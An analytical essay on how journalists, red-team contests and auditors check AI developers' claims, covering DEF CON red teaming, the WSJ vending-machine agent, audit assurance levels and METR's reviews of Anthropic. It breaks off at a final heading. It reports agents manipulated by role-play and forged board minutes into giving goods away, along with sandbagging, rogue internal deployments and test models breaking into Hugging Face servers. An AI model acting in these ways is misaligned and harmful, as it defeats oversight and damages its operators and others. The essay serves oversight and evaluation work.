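In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in New York. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM accredited more than 300 members of the press. Up to 500 spectators, most of them paying $25 a game, watched on closed-circuit television in an auditorium 35 floors below the players. They could follow every move without seeing how Deep Blue had chosen it.

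This became important after the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead shut down Kasparov's counterplay, which he thought no computer would do. It then overlooked a way for him to force a draw. Kasparov missed it too and resigned. He could not understand how the same machine could play so well and then make such a mistake, and he suggested that a human had helped it. IBM denied this.

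Schaeffer and Plaat give an innocent explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the disputed move instead of its usual three, because its calculations showed that the pawn-winning line was worse than it had first seemed. The draw was a few moves too deep for its search. To check this explanation, outsiders needed the logs, the computer's record of the moves it had considered. IBM released them in stages:

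- On 10 May, after the fifth game, Kasparov demanded that the record of the computer's reasoning be sealed. IBM agreed to leave a copy of the logs with a neutral party, according to Chandrasekaran (1997), in *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, a Washington Post report.
- On 11 May, after the final game, IBM said that it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Its team leader said that parts might eventually appear in scientific journals.
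- Soon after the match, Kasparov's side did receive the log of the second game. His spokesman said that it lacked the information they needed, according to Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*. In Time magazine's issue of 26 May, Kasparov wrote that he still did not have the complete printouts.
- IBM later put the logs on its website. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* places this after IBM had retired the machine but gives no date. A web archive holds a copy from July 2008, so they were public by then at the latest.

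In a reader comment under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on IBM's team, gave a less suspicious explanation for the delay. He wrote that IBM had given him copies in 1997 and had not thought publication important.

Kasparov's allegation of cheating was probably wrong. Chabris reports that the match's appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected it. Silver found that the leading chess programs of 2015 chose the same line as Deep Blue. Those programs were much stronger than anything available in 1997, so his test shows that a program can find the move by calculation alone, but not that Deep Blue found it without human help.

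The late release could not fully settle the question either, because IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them. If IBM had given them to the arbiter after each game, or published a hash of them, nobody could have suspected later changes. Someone would still have had to watch the computer room to rule out human help during play. The rules also let IBM modify the program between games, as *Deep Blue (chess computer)* notes, so the six games did not test one fixed system.

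IBM also sponsored the match it was competing in. Schaeffer and Plaat note that it paid the match officials, though they do not question the officials' integrity. IBM estimated that its free publicity was worth $500 million. The presence of journalists could not remove this conflict of interest.

### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a contest in which members of the public attacked chatbots from leading AI companies. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, described the contest as the first public event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, the companies supplied the models, and Scale AI built the platform.

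Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models. The organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, reports 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, slightly fewer messages than its headline states. The participants included 220 community college students. Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, told KQED that people from different backgrounds use language and think differently, which is a good reason to invite non-specialists too.

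The organisers decided what counted as a success. KQED describes a game board that offered 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Contestants had a reason to look for the failures that earned the most points, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the same problems. The challenges mostly tested the models' safeguards and reliability rather than dangerous skills.

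CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market. The finding was useful, but it came too late to help the companies decide whether to launch those models.

The results took longer to reach the public than the attendance figures. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reported that the organisers shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Humane Intelligence had published a report by April 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's disclosure that some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, and that government, corporate and civil-society partners saw it in advance. The authors say they did the analysis independently. Still, companies with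 a stake in the results helped to write up a test that was open to anyone at the convention.

The contest covered only text, and the average conversation had about nine messages, which leaves little room for slow or elaborate attacks. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers themselves said that public red teaming was no substitute for other measures.

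A follow-up contest was better designed to check a developer's claims. The organisers asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, a document describing what a model is supposed to do, as one of the winners explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A successful entry therefore showed that a specific published description was incomplete, which is more informative than another example of a chatbot misbehaving.

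### The vending machine at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal to try Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine. The agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. Anthropic chose the task and the models, and its partner Andon Labs built and installed the system. The journalists could say whatever they liked to the agent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself.

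Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in a Journal article that To Vima republished. The first version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Stern then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then announced a day of free goods. When another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

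The second version used a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and added another AI agent as its chief executive. This worked until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything became free again.

This is good evidence for letting in people from outside the field. The reporter who forged the minutes drew on her knowledge of corporate takeovers, which AI researchers might not have thought to use. It also shows the value of giving journalists time, since one who left after the first day could honestly have reported that Claudius was hard to fool.

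However, readers can learn less from the trial about Anthropic's openness than about the agent. Both models were already on sale, and Stern reports that Anthropic had seen many of the same problems in its own offices. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumes that the company knew how the trial would end. If so, Anthropic risked little by inviting the press, and it could present the result as a successful search for flaws. A company risks more when it invites reporters to a test whose failure would delay a launch.

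The Journal published a reporter's story with selected exchanges and did not present it as a controlled experiment. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its instructions as its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, said the model had fewer guardrails than the one customers use, and that earlier models would have done far worse. These claims may all be true, but readers could not check them from the article. To test Graham's comparison, someone would have to give an older model the same job and similar customers.

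Comparable newsroom tests of unreleased models are hard to find for 2026.

### Why a demonstration cannot show inability

One success shows that a system can do something, provided that witnesses can rule out a hidden human or a memorised answer. A failure shows only that the system did not succeed on that occasion, with those prompts and that budget. Public demonstrations therefore help the public check claims that a system has useful skills, because the developer has to produce a success, but not claims that it lacks dangerous ones, because failures are easy to stage.

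A failed demonstration rules out little. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An audience that watches 20 attempts has about an 82% chance of seeing only failures, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 95% confidence level, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 14%.

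Even that range assumes the attacker is no better at prompting the model than the person on stage. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill, evaluators therefore need many attempts, serious elicitation and usually a helpful-only version of the model. A journalist at a launch event is unlikely to have any of these.

### Embargoes and invitations

Early access under an embargo gives reporters time to try a product before they write about it, and they don't have to race each other to publish. A reviewer with a week can repeat a task, vary the wording and notice a problem that wouldn't show up in a short demonstration.

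The developer decides which reporters get early access. Reporters without an invitation have to write their first stories from the company's announcement, and those with one may worry about not being invited again. If an embargo also bars them from showing the model to outside experts, they can't get a second opinion before publication. The first stories appear when the company chooses, and a flaw that takes a month to find gets a smaller audience, which benefits the company even if it censors no one.

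Limited releases cause a similar problem. In October 2026, Google cited strong early benchmark results for Gemini 4 Argon while restricting the model to selected cyber defenders and partners, according to International Business Times UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Most readers and journalists could not try the model themselves, though Google may have had good safety reasons for the restriction.

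Newsrooms could reduce these problems by disclosing who invited them, how long they had, which version they used and what they had agreed not to publish. They could also insist on choosing their own tasks and keeping complete logs.

### Reporting without an invitation

Journalists can also check evaluations by obtaining documents and interviewing the people involved, which can reveal facts that nobody could learn by watching a model answer questions. For example, the Associated Press used unnamed sources to report that staff at the American government's testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office, and Reuters has reported on evaluators' contracts.

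Careful reading of public announcements also helps. When OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside groups assess its models during training, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Readers who saw only the promise could easily have assumed the arrangements were already in place.

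This kind of reporting can cover parts of an evaluation that a company would leave out of a demonstration, such as a cancelled test or an argument about whether to release. But it depends on people who may be breaking a confidentiality agreement by talking, and readers often can't judge an anonymous source's motives. Reporters can also receive documents long after the model has gone on sale. Even with a full set of test logs, a reporter may need a specialist to explain whether they support the company's claim.

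## The case for confidential audits with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publicity alone cannot justify trust in the companies that build the most capable models. Much of the evidence that would settle a safety claim is confidential, often for good reason. For example, a developer that published its analysis of how someone might build a weapon with its model would help potential attackers. Supporters of confidential audits also think that however much access journalists and the public get, they will always need specialists to interpret the evidence. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors study the evidence privately and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as accountants do with company finances.

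Advocates of confidential audits expect public evidence to become less informative over time. Developers may use their riskiest models only inside the company, where the public cannot test them, and may publish less about safeguards as misuse grows. When several models work together on a problem, their final answer reveals little about how they reached it. A very capable model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

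Outsiders already struggle to check what developers publish. *From Claim to Check* covers 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and reports that readers could directly verify only 21% of them using the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the setting where the tests were run. Developers could fix the first two by writing better documents, so the result supports fuller publication as well as confidential audits.

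### Wrong conclusions from correct findings

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company as well as its models. An auditor that treats one part of a company as representative of the rest can mislead readers about the danger the company poses, even if it is right about everything it examined. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and overlooking the others. A developer usually has many models, including research versions, models adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled while the company's engineers use a more dangerous model that the auditor never saw.

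Even if an auditor examines the right system, it may change afterwards. The developer can give the same model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a different model. The authors call this configuration drift. For example, a finding about a chatbot that cannot browse the web may no longer hold once its developer turns browsing on.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but help with it when a harness breaks the work into a long series of harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. The auditor therefore needs to test the model together with its harness and controls.

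The fourth error comes from mismatched security boundaries. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights on a poorly defended system. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. The paper notes that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

To avoid these errors, the authors want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Examining governance includes learning who decides on a release and what pressures the writers of safety documents face, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust those documents.

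### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits can cover all of this, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. An AAL depends on the auditor's access, its methods and how much of the company it examines. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only what an evaluator gets to see and for how long. Some of the evidence in an audit takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

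| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the model's reasoning; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable already |
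| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; checks for sandbagging; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
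| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware and facilities; full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The paper's cost estimates, which were very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

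Audits at the lower two levels can detect errors, and those at the higher two also aim to detect deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents that should support it. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, and can catch negligence or a company reporting only its most favourable results. But it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled are typical.

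Auditors need different methods to drop that assumption, because they cannot sample the logs of a training run they don't know about. At AAL-3, they would therefore use compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power and matching it to known work. If known projects accounted for only 85% of the total, the company would have to explain the other 15%, which might include an undisclosed model. At AAL-4, auditors would also inspect the hardware and use logs that reveal tampering, to check whether the company had falsified the measurements. The authors think governments may need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

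For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A company could therefore meet both recommendations without an auditor ever testing whether it was lying, which is awkward for readers who want audits because they distrust developers. The lower levels are still useful, because an honest mistake about a dangerous model can do as much harm as a lie.

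Any of these conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks. The authors propose that each one specify the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when these change significantly. A company would have to tell its auditor about such changes in advance.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its current models pose little danger of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them using non-public material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its planned redactions. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

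A later review was more critical. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

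METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim. One serious problem was that the lowest probability staff could select in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 staff privately put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand, so the survey was far too imprecise to show that a risk is very low.

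The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. It told staff that their responses would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher tier of Anthropic's safety policy, and it labelled the key table as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose an answer other than "unlikely" to clarify their responses, but did not follow up with those who chose "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

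METR found gaps in the argument as well. Anthropic treated automated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, without explaining why AI research would be automated first. It also reasoned that the risk was low as long as AI research was not fully automated. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress by running all the experiments and analysing the results, even if humans still chose the direction of research.

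Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field despite months of use. If METR had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A reader who looked only at whether METR and Anthropic agreed would have missed this.

Anthropic had written that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold, but it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" from its description of the improvements to the model's tools, which slightly overstated the survey's result. METR expected Anthropic to fix both points, so it published an updated review without those criticisms alongside the original. The updated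 version still found the evidence inadequate.

The missing answer was a small error, but readers of the public report could not have discovered it. METR also needed access to the non-public questionnaire to find the problems in the questionnaire's wording. These findings are good evidence for Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors need access to internal documents. METR reached these findings without studying the model's internals.

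However, the arrangement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto the whole review. It did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR lists the first, from 20 October, as covering misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

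For this review, METR could compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody could have found this discrepancy by testing the model or watching someone else test it.

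### The Frontier Risk Report

In a review, the auditor starts from the developer's argument and can easily overlook a danger the developer never raised. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead chose its own question, asking whether AI agents working inside leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR also drew on its own tests, public research and a red-team exercise carried out inside Anthropic.

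METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, asking what harmful actions they could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive determined efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk up to that time.

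METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and drew its own conclusions. The companies "had no editorial control" over that report, according to METR posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval.

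This rule kept a company from softening the auditor's conclusions but let it remove facts that would have helped readers judge them. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it acknowledged was subjective. Partly to preserve its working relationships, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

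Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Publicly naming the participants at the start would have prevented silent withdrawals, though fewer companies might have agreed to join.

### The assessment of research at Anthropic

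Later in 2026, METR spent longer inside a single company, Anthropic. It had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers there between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

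Anthropic announced during this period that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes much the same case as Brundage and colleagues: the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

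METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

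When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) was less careful about what METR had measured. It reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's about well-specified tasks.

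The exercise comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2, because it lasted for months and drew on staff interviews and internal records. But it examined only one question, and readers saw little of what METR had learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

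That is a plausible reason, since a study of what speeds up AI research would interest any competitor. But METR's best estimate of about two depends heavily on how one analyses the data, and other researchers can't see most of the evidence behind it. If that evidence were public, they could try their own analyses and perhaps narrow the range.

### AVERI's pilot audits

Miles Brundage, the January paper's lead author, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to put the paper's ideas into practice. The nonprofit promotes outside audits of leading AI companies and is helping to develop standards for those audits. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage had worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024.

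In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described AVERI as a kind of think tank that planned some pilot audits, which would take the field "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". In other words, AVERI would try to show that a new kind of audit is possible, but it does not mainly intend to be an auditor and would leave routine audits to others. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a completed pilot.

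A pilot would probably be most useful at AAL-2 or above. The paper estimated that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. METR's work shows that a company will let outsiders read internal documents and interview its staff. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could cover a whole company, including its security and computing hardware, and combine the results into one conclusion. The paper proposes that a lead auditor hire specialists for such an audit and take responsibility for all of the work.

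### Trusting an auditor's hidden evidence

Confidential audits require readers to trust the auditor instead of the developer. A reader who can't see the evidence may not be able to tell a careful auditor from a careless or timid one. Payment and the choice of auditor also affect this trust, but the problem would remain even if the auditor had no financial ties to the company.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing. Companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants can audit in private because they largely agree on how to measure a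 company's profits, but AI researchers still have to work out their methods and need to see one another's evidence to do so.

This objection is more serious when a finding depends on the auditor's judgement. If an auditor reports that a company followed its release procedure, readers mostly need to trust that the auditor is honest and checked properly. If the auditor estimates how much AI has accelerated research, readers also need to trust its interpretation of the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

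METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is a partial answer, because it sets out publicly what an assessment should investigate. METR wants assessors to study a developer's internal incidents and to examine whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. Shared questions would make it easier to compare assessments and criticise their methods, even if some of the evidence stayed private.

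Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards that readers could use without seeing the confidential material. The first is to publish the terms of access, including who hired the auditor, what it could examine and whether the company could block publication. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluators, has drafted baseline terms for such contracts, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. METR's account of its spring review is a good example because it discloses a veto that Anthropic never used.

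The auditor should also state its assurance level, the risks it covered, and anything it excluded and why. Readers who understand little of the technical work can still see that "we found no evidence of danger in three weeks" is a much weaker claim than "we examined every large training run". If the company refused access without a good reason, the paper proposes that the auditor treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditing standards allow. Otherwise a company could get a favourable report by withholding damaging evidence.

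Readers can learn from redaction notes when a conclusion depends on something they can't see. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the autumn assessment gave it the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information. Readers also can't judge from a note whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence.

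Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and at AAL-3 an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports. Auditors would have to document their methods and evidence well enough for another auditor to check the result. The financial precedent is only moderately encouraging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest persisted after the reforms and that the public still expects audits to guarantee the absence of fraud, which auditors don't promise.

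Giving more people access also creates more chances for a leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

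Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. They can also use secure computing environments that protect the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems not in commercial use. If the evidence never leaves the company, an oversight body will need its own right to examine it there, and the company will have to preserve it until then.

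## The case for keeping parts of an evaluation secret

Confidential audits assume that some evidence has to stay hidden, and developers and governments give four main reasons for this: a finding may be hazardous, thieves may try to steal the model's weights, competitors may learn trade secrets, and test questions lose their value once developers know them. People often call all four "security", but each justifies hiding a different part of an evaluation, and none justifies hiding all of it.

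### Four reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some findings are dangerous. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may produce usable instructions, and attacking its safeguards may produce a working bypass. When the UK institute's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, publishing the exact method immediately would have given it to malicious users. OpenAI could still disclose that such a method existed. A bypass is fairly harmless once the developer has blocked it, so it need not stay secret, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

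Publishing even a score alone carries some risk, because criminals can use it to find a model that is unusually good at hacking. But companies that sell such models usually advertise the models' abilities anyway.

Developers can also publish a lot about a dangerous event without helping attackers much. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing against government secrecy about AI testing, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts on the same day.

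Protecting a model's weights is mainly a reason to restrict access to them, rather than to limit what evaluators publish. The weights are the files that hold what the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to limit who can reach the files and to keep their location secret. But an evaluation report doesn't need to include the weights, and it can identify the file with a hash, which doesn't reveal the contents.

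One reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets, such as a model's design, its training data and the company's research methods. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. This reason is the easiest to apply too broadly, because almost any internal fact has some commercial value, including one that is merely embarrassing. Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact, so an auditor who has seen the material should say whether the redaction seems justified. Many trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a developer could agree to release the material later.

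Testers have to keep test questions secret because a model can memorise the answers if the questions leak into its training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a 100-question test without having seen them. If 30 of the questions have leaked and it has memorised their answers, it will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58%. Transcripts also have to stay private if they reveal the questions. The tester can usually publish everything once the test is retired.

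An evaluation's questions can stay secret while its rules are public, as at the Mathematical Olympiad. The score threshold that triggers extra scrutiny is a partial exception, because a developer might train its model to score just below a published threshold. However, hiding the threshold from the public doesn't prevent this if the developer knows it.

The table compares the four reasons with the five things a tester can disclose.

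| Reason | Plan | Conduct | Exact system | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous findings | Tasks that would instruct an attacker | Nothing | Safeguard weaknesses not yet fixed | Working methods and dangerous transcripts | Technical details of the danger |
| Model weights | Nothing | Where evaluators worked and how the company protected the files | The weights themselves | Large sets of raw outputs that would help someone copy the model | Nothing |
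| Trade secrets | The company's own test methods, in some cases | Internal tools | Design and training data | Internal figures that would help rivals | Commercial plans |
| Test questions | Questions and answers | Nothing | Nothing | Transcripts that reveal questions | Nothing |

None of these entries covers the fact that a test took place, who ran it, or the general scoring rules. A company may want to hide an unreleased model's existence, but that reason no longer applies after launch.

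### Executive Order 14409

The American government's framework for testing frontier models is an example of officials keeping much more than this secret. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to produce two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The order allows agencies to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

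The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- help choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

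Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

The order did not classify the framework, but it did not require anyone to publish it either, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also made no provision for public transparency.

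### Whether participation is voluntary

Participation is legally voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

What happened that June made refusal look less attractive. On 12 June, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that no one had used before to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. By then OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, apparently at the government's request.

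Critics on both sides of American politics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, reached much the same conclusion.

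The export controls were separate from the framework, and a developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule. But every developer has now seen how quickly the government can take a model off the market. If developers therefore feel obliged to take part, the case for secrecy is weaker, because a rule that companies feel they must follow needs to be more public than a private arrangement they can freely refuse.

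### What the White House kept back

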